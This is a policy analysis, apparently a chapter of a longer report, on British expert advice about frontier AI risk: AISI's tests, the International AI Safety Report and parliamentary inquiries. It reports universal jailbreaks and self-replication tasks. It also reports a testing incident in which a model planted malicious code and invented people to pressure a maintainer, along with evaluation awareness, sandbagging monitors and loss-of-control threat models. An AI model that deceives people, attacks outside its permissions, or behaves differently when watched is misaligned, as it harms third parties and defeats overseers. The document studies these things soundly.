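| Software | Tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Self-replication | 11 simplified tasks, such as obtaining computing power | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |

The tasks in the last row are the closest AISI came to measuring loss of control. The best models were fairly good at the early stages of copying themselves, such as getting money and computing power, and bad at the later ones, such as keeping a copy running. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought real attempts were unlikely to succeed.

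AISI also tested safeguards by having its own experts pose as attackers and try to get around them. They found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested. In tests of biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, this took ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The increase suggests that companies can make misuse much harder when they try, though simple tricks that anyone could find still worked on some other recent models.

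Most of these figures were already old when AISI published them, because the newest models it covered dated from October 2025. The cyber results became outdated fastest. At that time models rarely got past the second or third of nine flags in a simulated attack. By the spring of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. In December AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish was doubling about every eight months. In May it reported that the length was doubling every few months and that the pace was increasing.

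AISI found in 2026 that two recent models that anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This matters for a law based on testing before release, because a capability that a developer guards in January may be free to download by the summer.

### What novices did in a real laboratory

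A person who can write a good laboratory procedure may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with the practical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. One group could use the leading AI models of the time and the other only the internet. Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without).

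Nine people succeeded in all, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered participants somewhat, made no difference, or helped them quite a lot.

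Small differences at each step would compound over a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent steps, the whole project would be 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times as likely to succeed. With the lowest and highest plausible values in place of 1.4, the project would be about a fifth as likely to succeed or more than a hundred times as likely. Real steps are not independent, and the trial found no sign of such a large overall benefit. But because small effects can compound, it would be rash to conclude from the lack of a significant difference that there is no danger.

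The trial does give strong reason not to estimate risk directly from a written test. AISI's figure of 4.7 was for writing a procedure, and multiplying the chance of an attack by it would assume that writing was the hard part. The biosecurity experts whom Williams and colleagues questioned in 2025 may have made a similar assumption. They judged that a very deadly man-made epidemic would become five times as likely once AI matched virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The trial suggests that a fivefold increase is too high for novices using the models of mid-2025. It may not be too high for people with some training, whom the trial did not study, or for the much stronger models of late 2026.

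AISI has contrary evidence. It reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since the keenest people probably asked the model more questions and also worked harder. Another trial with current models would be more useful to ministers than another set of test questions, although it would take months and the models would be out of date by the end.

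### Access by permission

AISI can test only what developers choose to give it access to, and it has no power to demand a model or stop a release. By July 2026 it had access agreements with the major developers, according to the last annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026).

The agreements held in 2026, but ministers had to work to keep them. Narayan told Parliament in October that Britain had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Some of the talks took place at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland, and others at the United Nations. AISI was then testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The talks suggest that Britain's access was not secure, and the US government's part in them suggests that Washington could affect what British testers can see.

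Access also varies in quality. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), so it cannot always find out what a determined thief could do with a stolen copy. It has listed this as one reason it may underestimate how capable models are.

AISI needs the companies' goodwill, which could make its testers gentle with them, and its publications give some support to this worry. In the trends report it named no models or companies, so readers could learn that some recent systems had weak safeguards but not which ones. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards. But during 2026 AISI published critical findings about named models from Anthropic and OpenAI,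 both of which it relies on for access. In September, for example, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models.

AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret because a list of what weapon-makers find difficult would help them. As a result, virologists outside the government cannot judge whether the tasks are the right ones. AISI has tried to make up for this by publishing its methods and much of its software, including Inspect, a platform that other testers can use. Outsiders can use these to check how AISI calculates its scores.

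### The tests that reached real people

In July 2026, AI models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations during AISI's own testing. AISI had run a simulated cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' filters for cyber misuse turned off. Of the 10 runs in which a model took such action, nine were among the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused.

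AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut the tests down within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI found no evidence of real harm. It said that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with weaker models, but admitted that it had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, which gave the model reason to think it could not succeed within the rules. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work at the start of October.

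The incident gave ministers a documented case of a model deceiving strangers without anyone telling it to, which no panel of experts could have offered. It also showed that the government's specialists could misjudge the technology they had been hired to assess. AISI said it would ask METR, an American non-profit that tests models, for an independent review. METR grew out of ARC Evals, one of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first partners in 2023, a sign of how few organisations can do this work.

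### When a model recognises the test

The incident also strengthened a much older worry, that a model might behave differently because it knows someone is testing it. It might deliberately do badly so that testers underestimate it, which is called sandbagging, or it might behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models planning to underperform, using an automatic monitor to read the models' written reasoning. It found none, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor could have missed a model that did not write its plan down. AISI also told some models to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, and tried to catch them. Tools that examine a model's internal activity worked well on small models but became less accurate when a larger model did a more complex task.

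Models are recognising tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) cited figures Anthropic had published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records from one set of tests, reviewers using tools that read the model's internal state concluded that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema pointed out, Anthropic gave little estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

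A model that thinks it is in a test may behave worse, so the direction of the effect is hard to guess. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when six AISI researchers recreated the July incident in simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave bad arguments for this. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

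Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if a model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. This is sensible, since a model that can persuade itself that real people are fake will also be dangerous outside a test. There is no equally simple rule for interpreting good behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's investigation, so outsiders can at least compare the two accounts.

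### What a clean result is worth

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. No number of failures shows that it can't. Suppose a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests. The highest rate of misbehaviour *p* that is still consistent with this, at the usual 95% standard, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 3%. If people then used the model a million times a day in similar circumstances, it could misbehave 30,000 times a day.

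GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, took unauthorised action in one of 35 runs. If that was its true rate, AISI would have had about a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong in ten runs. Running more tests helps to catch rare behaviour, but not if the tests differ from real use in a way that the model can detect, or if someone builds a better scaffold soon afterwards.

AISI describes its results as a snapshot and warns that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world. Since 2024 it has also worked on safety cases, a method that engineers use for aircraft and nuclear plants. The developer sets out a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and reviewers challenge each step. One AISI template is for arguing that a model cannot carry out a cyber attack. This argument is the easiest to test, but it gets harder to make as models improve. Once a developer can no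 longer make it, they have to argue that their safeguards will work or that the model will not try to do harm. AISI's letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026 gave little reason for confidence in either.

### The American counterpart

The US testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has worked closely with AISI. They jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. By November the two bodies were in very different positions. ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials at the American centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the news website The Information had reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House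 (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)).

The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Critics feared that the White House might alter its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President might bring the centre more attention and money.

Britain made a similar move in July, when it brought AISI into the Prime Minister's office. Hogarth had reported to a Prime Minister as well as a department from the start. Working close to political leaders is therefore a poor test of independence. The better test is whether the testers can still publish something awkward. AISI did so in August 2026, within two weeks of the announcement that it would move. It published an account of its own mistakes and named the two companies whose models were involved,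 though no law protects its right to publish such accounts.

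## The International AI Safety Report: many experts, one text

AISI's staff also run the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a much larger exercise in expert advice. The report summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them.

The report began at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, for which GO-Science had written its paper on future risks. On the second day, the countries present agreed to support an independent study of the science of frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) announced the agreement and Britain's choice of chair, Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and already sat on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament,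 the participants also agreed that future decisions on AI safety must rest on appropriate evidence.

The summit that commissioned the report was an unusual client for expert advice because it lasted two days, had no power to make law and ended before the writing began. Thirty governments wanted the evidence but had no shared decision to make with it, so nobody could tell the writers what the report would be used for.

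### Who writes it and who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. Bengio chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say over the scope and wording. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

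The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts. About a third of them, Bengio and 30 others, led the work or wrote the text. The rest were 32 senior advisers and 33 people nominated by governments and international bodies. The report carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair.

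Outside review has grown with each edition. Bengio excluded companies from reviewing the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to avoid conflicts of interest, and consulted only a few civil society groups. Fourteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the first full report. Eighteen reviewed the second, this time including OpenAI. Subject specialists now check early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined version. The writers and Bengio decide which comments to adopt.

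The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* claims that neither industry nor governments had any influence over its content, but both commented on drafts and the writers made changes in response. It would be more accurate to say that they had no control over it. Some of the nominees were also government employees. Britain's nominee was first Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and then Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

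The secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people from AISI and five from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec to which Bengio belongs. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises Bengio on whom to appoint, collates the panel's comments, coordinates the edits and helps to make the text suitable for policymakers. This gives AISI some influence over the report, though not a vote. The writers also use AISI's tests of whether models can copy themselves, so a British minister who cites the report on that subject is partly citing work by the government's own staff.

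### The climate panel as a model

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes the report as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Like the IPCC, it summarises existing research, includes experts nominated by governments and avoids recommending policies.

Bengio's report and the IPCC's differ most in who approves the text. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to keep it faithful to the evidence. A delegation that dislikes a sentence can hold up the session until everyone accepts a new one, whereas no government has that power over Bengio's report.

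The IPCC's line-by-line government approval is slow and tends to make the wording cautious, but a government that has approved a sentence about rising seas can't easily dismiss it later. The AI report doesn't need this approval, so British ministers can praise it without accepting anything in it. But Bengio's team can publish every year, while the IPCC's full assessments take most of a decade. Doing without line-by-line approval was probably the right choice for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

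The IPCC also defines its terms for likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. The International AI Safety Report uses ordinary English words for likelihood, without a numerical scale.

### Three editions and two updates

| Edition | Published | Experts | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
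| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Two Key Updates | October and November 2025 | More than 100 for the second | More than 30 countries and international bodies for the second |
| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 named countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

Bengio's team timed the three main editions for international summits, finishing the interim report for Seoul, the first full report for Paris and the second for India.

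The United States is missing from the 2026 list, while China still backs the report. An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the earlier panels, but Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back the second report. Most leading developers are American, so the government best placed to act on the findings is no longer a sponsor.

The February 2026 edition appears to be the latest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November, still cited it.

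### Loss of control, described three times

Loss of control is a good test of how the report handles disagreement, because every edition covers it and the experts have never agreed about it.

| Edition | Current systems | Future systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Broad agreement that they pose no significant risk | Some experts think loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some see a low-likelihood risk that deserves consideration because it would be so severe |
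| 2025 | Broad consensus that they lack the necessary capabilities | For the next several years, some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some see a "modest-likelihood" risk that warrants attention |
| 2026 | They show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a dangerous level | Some think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to merit attention because of its severity |

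The middle group's "low" likelihood became "modest" in 2025. By 2026 the key findings described only two groups, neither of which was said to think loss of control simply likely. These changes could reflect new evidence, different contributors or an editor shortening a paragraph. Readers cannot tell which, because the International AI Safety Report never gives the number of experts who hold each view, so "some" could mean three of the 96 or 50 of them.

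The wording matters because other people reuse it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the 2025 passage as its evidence that experts disagree.

None of the three editions gives a probability of loss of control in its summary, and the detailed sections of the 2024 and 2026 editions don't either. The 2024 edition says that there was no agreed method for estimating one, and that scientists' opinions could offer guidance but "cannot replace" research. Surveys of experts had already produced such numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD. The policy seems to be to use numbers for progress, which anyone can check within a few years, but not for catastrophe. This is reasonable, though it leaves a minister with very little to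 put into the national risk assessment.

The 2026 writers did improve the explanation of why experts disagree. They set out three things that would all have to be true for people to lose control:

1. AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control, such as hiding their actions, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown.
2. They have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, because someone directs them to or because training has left them misaligned.
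3. People deploy them where they have the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to move money.

If each step depends on the ones before it, the probability of losing control is roughly

*P* = *P*(capability) × *P*(propensity, given capability) × *P*(opportunity, given both).

Suppose a sceptic puts these at 20%, 30% and 50%, and a worried colleague puts them at 80%, 70% and 90%. Multiplying them gives 3% for the sceptic and about 50% for the colleague. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of four on any one step, but by a factor of almost 17 overall. This calculation, which is not in the source, shows how experts can end up very far apart even if neither holds a strange view about any single step.

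The third step is also the most useful for a government, because ministers can't settle whether future models will be misaligned, but they can restrict what models may do in a power station or a bank. The International AI Safety Report lists rules on access and permissions among the decisions facing policymakers, and notes that restricting AI in critical places would also reduce its benefits.

The evidence on current systems dated quickly. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report described most of the worrying behaviour as something researchers had seen in laboratories, where models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. That summer, AI agents left test environments and attacked real organisations. People stopped them, so these incidents don't meet the report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The main finding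 may still be correct, but the supporting evidence was badly out of date by August.

### What British ministers have done with it

Ministers have welcomed every edition. In May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said in a UK government press release that the work would play a "substantial role" in discussions at the Seoul summit. In a joint foreword to the 2025 edition, her successor Peter Kyle and a French minister called it a tool to inform policy. In a 2026 foreword, Kanishka Narayan called it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders".

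No British decision is known to have been based on the report. Donelan expected it to inform a discussion, and the two forewords describe how it could be used, not anything the government had done because of it. When the government had to explain new dangers to Parliament in September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) began with AISI's tests and the summer's incidents.

This is not very surprising, since ministers have their own testers, whose results are newer and concern particular models. There is also no British proposal for the report to assess. Its best-known idea, the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, can be cited by both supporters and opponents of a law.

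The report might have been most useful for drafting the bill that Labour promised. The 2025 edition lists questions that researchers broadly agree it would help to answer, such as which risk thresholds should trigger safety measures and how policymakers can best get information from developers. The 2026 edition adds that it is still hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory measures are justified. A department could have used these almost unchanged as consultation questions.

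The report may also have had an influence that ministers would be unlikely to cite. It supplies the common definitions that officials need when they negotiate with 30 other governments. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list. Britain's first two members were already advising ministers.

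### Complaints and replies

The report covers only general-purpose AI, and in 2026 the writers narrowed it further to "emerging risks" at the frontier. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They say that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that other bodies, particularly a new UN scientific panel, can cover the rest. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers subjects ranging from human rights to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

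The report's narrow scope leaves out less about catastrophic risk than one might expect. It still covers some specialised biological tools, because it counts models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecule as general-purpose, on the grounds that people can adapt them to other tasks.

The complaint about speed is harder to answer. Work on the first full report stopped on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

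*Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025) explains that Bengio's team responded with shorter Key Updates because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The second covered safeguards and risk management. The updates help, but they too summarise research that others have already published. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, a figure from December 2025 would be about a fifth of the correct figure a year later.

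The ban on policy recommendations was deliberate. It lets governments and contributors who disagree about regulation work together on a summary of the science. Bengio's team didn't keep to the rule perfectly, since they wrote in the interim report's conclusion that the precautionary principle implied an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks, which is a recommendation to spend money. But going much further would probably have lost them some sponsors. Each government has to turn the findings into policy options itself, and in Britain no published document does this for a frontier AI law.

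The last complaint is that Bengio, who holds strong views, appoints the authors and has the final say on the text. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). That is much stronger than any of the report's findings on loss of control.

The main reply is that Bengio has appointed people who disagree with him. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are very worried about advanced AI, but also Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about such fears. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the report's writers. Bengio has also stressed that the UK government agreed to let the scientists work with complete independence. References carry an asterisk if an AI company published the work or, for a preprint, employs at least half its authors, so readers can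 see how much of the evidence comes from industry.

Only one panel member recorded an objection in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. He also wanted more on human rights and regulation. Neither of the later reports lists an appendix of differing views in its contents, though members could have recorded objections in footnotes.

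Only one of the 32 nominees dissented. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have thought a public objection was worth the trouble. Outsiders could better judge which if they could read the comments on the drafts. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments along with the authors' responses, but the rules for the AI report don't require Bengio to do so.

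## Parliament's inquiries: the same question put to different witnesses

Select committees publish expert evidence verbatim and name the witnesses, so anyone can look up what a particular expert told MPs. The International AI Safety Report doesn't identify which of its contributors think loss of control is likely. Between February 2024 and November 2026, four committees reported on how Britain should govern AI. The two that reported in 2024 were satisfied with relying mainly on existing regulators, while the two that reported in 2026 wanted new laws and a new regulator.

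### How a committee consults

A committee first sets its terms of reference, the questions it wants to answer. It usually issues a call for evidence, which anyone can answer, and then chooses far fewer people to question in public. It may appoint a specialist adviser, normally an academic, who helps members find witnesses and understand the answers. The chair proposes a draft report, which the members amend and agree, by a vote if necessary. The government has two months to respond, according to the note on Parliament's website at the top of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). This deadline is a convention, and ministers often miss it.

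Committees can demand documents and summon witnesses, but they have few ways to punish someone who refuses, especially someone abroad. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. Nobody can sue witnesses in a British court over what they tell a committee, a protection that no government consultation offers. This helps former employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, though it may not stop an American company from suing in the United States.

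The politicians on a committee listen to witnesses who disagree and decide whom to believe, rather than averaging their answers, so the committee's report is a political judgement of expert evidence. Its footnotes usually give the numbers of the questions and answers it relied on, so readers can check the transcript.

### Peers who thought safety had become too narrow

According to a UK Parliament transcript, the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee told witnesses that the committee would concentrate on how large language models were likely to develop in the next three years. It would also judge whether the 2023 white paper had taken the right approach and whether regulators could fulfil the role it set out for them.

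The peers heard 41 witnesses, and their specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. One witness, Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face, stressed disclosure and transparency. Another, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute that is now AISI, was uneasy that private companies were defining the frontier of the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

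The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) expresses likelihood in words but, unlike GO-Science, attaches dates to them. It says a catastrophe causing thousands of British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage is unlikely within three years, though it doesn't rule one out. It considers it almost certain that no existential risk will materialise within three years, and highly likely that none will within a decade. On the intelligence analysts' yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90%, which would leave a 10–20% chance of an existential disaster by 2034, surely higher than the peers intended.

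The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that the peers considered fears for human existence exaggerated and cared more about near-term dangers such as cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation. They also wanted ministers to put more effort into AI's opportunities. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarises their argument that Britain would otherwise lose influence and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

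The peers also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules that suit it. They recommended safeguards against capture and groupthink in the department and the regulators. Their two complaints are related, because officials who hear about catastrophe mainly from the largest developers may write rules that only those developers can meet.

The peers still asked the new institute to work out how an AI catastrophe might come about and what the warning signs would be, and they recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. When the Lords debated the report that November, the speaker presenting it repeated the call for compulsory tests and stressed that they must be proportionate (Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)). The committee had asked for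 a stronger law on testing than Britain has today, although newspapers presented it as dismissing AI safety.

### MPs who trusted the existing regulators

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked more broadly how Britain should govern AI of every kind. Its interim report of August 2023 set out twelve challenges, including bias, copyright and the possibility that AI threatens human life. On 8 November 2023, less than a week after the Bletchley summit, the committee questioned Matt Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister there, and Emran Mian, a senior official. The committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), ends at question 755 of the inquiry.

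The final report, *Governance of AI*, appeared on 28 May 2024, after Rishi Sunak had called an election, and the MPs addressed it to the next government. In their press summary, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, they endorsed the white paper's approach of leaving AI to existing regulators, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if those regulators lacked the necessary powers. They also thought £10 million was far too little to prepare the regulators.

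On frontier AI, the MPs were most critical about access. They found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to this at Bletchley. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs called on the next government to name any developer that had refused. Naming a company is easy and needs no new law, but a tester that depends on companies' goodwill may be reluctant to do it.

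### A human rights inquiry that would ban superintelligence

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has twelve members, six from each House. In July 2025 it began examining whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, with witnesses including academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and ethics at Birmingham, advised the committee.

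Most of the evidence concerned things that were already happening: sexual deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects people from ethnic minorities, software that flags workers for discipline, and facial recognition in public places. The committee concluded that the law was patchy and let powerful developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. Ministers had made much the same point in 2024, using the example of a made-up accountancy firm.

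The committee asked for an AI bill that would set stricter duties for riskier systems, require approval before anyone could supply or use the most dangerous ones, and create a single independent regulator. It also wanted developers to carry out due diligence, with the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions.

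The MPs and peers recommend a ban on developing or providing very powerful AI, such as AGI or superintelligence, that risks "widespread and very serious harm", including by escaping effective human control. They would settle the exact list of prohibitions after a public consultation. The other three committees are not known to have proposed anything that goes this far.

The ban is surprising in a report about discrimination, privacy and redress, whose contents page has no heading on catastrophic risk. It does not appear in the report's summary or in the committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The press release's examples of what to prohibit are subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling and biometric data. The committee did question one prominent specialist on loss of control, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville,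 who has long argued that people could not control a superintelligent machine. He appeared in December 2025 alongside Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies how people use AI, according to the transcript *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

The ban follows from the committee's way of reasoning about rights. A minister who weighs harms against benefits needs some idea of how likely a disaster is, but a human rights lawyer can start from the duty to protect life and ask whether anyone may impose such a danger on people who haven't agreed to it. That approach gives most weight to the severity of the harm, and a rough belief that the harm is possible may be enough. The drawback is that the ban's scope depends on what counts as a "risk". If a 1 in 10 million chance of losing control counts, the law would forbid a great deal of useful AI, and if only a serious chance counts,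 someone still has to define "serious".

### Eleven witnesses in one afternoon

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up catastrophic risk through its work on economics. In July 2026 its MPs questioned ministers, including Kanishka Narayan, about AI and jobs (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). In September they invited the four leading American developers to a hearing on security. The hearing was still part of their work on economic strategy, but the proposed questions went beyond economics. The committee proposed to ask whether the law should require safety tests before release, whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of incidents, including evidence that human control was failing, and what would stop competition from driving safety standards down (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic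 invited to appear before Business Committee*).

The hearing on 13 October had three panels, each starting an hour after the last. The witness list, published as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), was:

| Panel | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler (Guidelight AI Standards), Geoffrey Irving (Resolution) |
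| Companies | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) |
| Government | Henry de Zoete (AISI), Cat Little (Cabinet Office), Alexandra Jones (the business department) |

The first panel included staff who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. A former OpenAI researcher told the MPs that AI companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks, and that an Anthropic employee had put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%, as Koopman reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (2026). The 5% figure is a second-hand report of one person's guess. An organiser using the IDEA protocol would have asked for the time period, the range and the reasons before recording it.

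The order of the panels compensates for some of this. The MPs put the researchers' claims straight to the companies, then questioned the officials who test the companies' models. Nobody in GO-Science's workshops or the forecasting tournaments had to answer a former colleague's accusation in public an hour after hearing it. The weakness is that the companies mostly sent policy staff. Judging by their job titles, three of the four company witnesses would have been answering as non-researchers if an MP had asked exactly how a laboratory contains a model during training.

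The committee announced a long-term inquiry the next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It would issue narrow calls for evidence on particular questions instead of starting with one general call. It would also publish short reports and keep the inquiry open so that it could return to old recommendations. This design addresses a problem that members of the human rights committee had admitted, that no report could keep pace with AI. It also gives less influence to people the committee hasn't thought to invite.

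The MPs agreed *Guardrails for growth* on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing. Their main conclusion on severe risk was that frontier AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its dangers. They probably based this on the first panel's evidence, since the footnote cites a few low-numbered questions. They also pointed to AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. They cited a speech from the day of the hearing in which Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. Such interest is much weaker evidence than the uplift studies that AISI runs, and none of the day's eleven witnesses was listed as a biologist.

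The committee proposed safeguards that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates of how likely a catastrophe was, and made no estimate of its own. It found ten gaps, and put first the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. Before a model's release, the state had no right to examine it, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no control over what companies did with it internally, and no requirement to produce evidence of safety. At release, there were too few safeguards for downloadable models, which nobody can recall once downloaded and many of which come from China. After release, Britain lacked compulsory incident reporting, a power to restrict or halt a model, adequate liability and proper protection for whistleblowers.

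The MPs wanted a regulator separate from AISI. A good reason to keep them apart is that developers may be less frank with testers who can also punish them. But the regulator would compete with AISI for the same small number of specialists, and without its own it would have to rely on AISI's findings.

### Witnesses, question or date?

| Inquiry | Main question | Position on severe risk | Position on law |
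|---|---|---|---|
| Lords communications committee, February 2024 | How will language models develop over three years, and is the white paper right? | Catastrophe unlikely within three years | Mandatory tests for the riskiest models |
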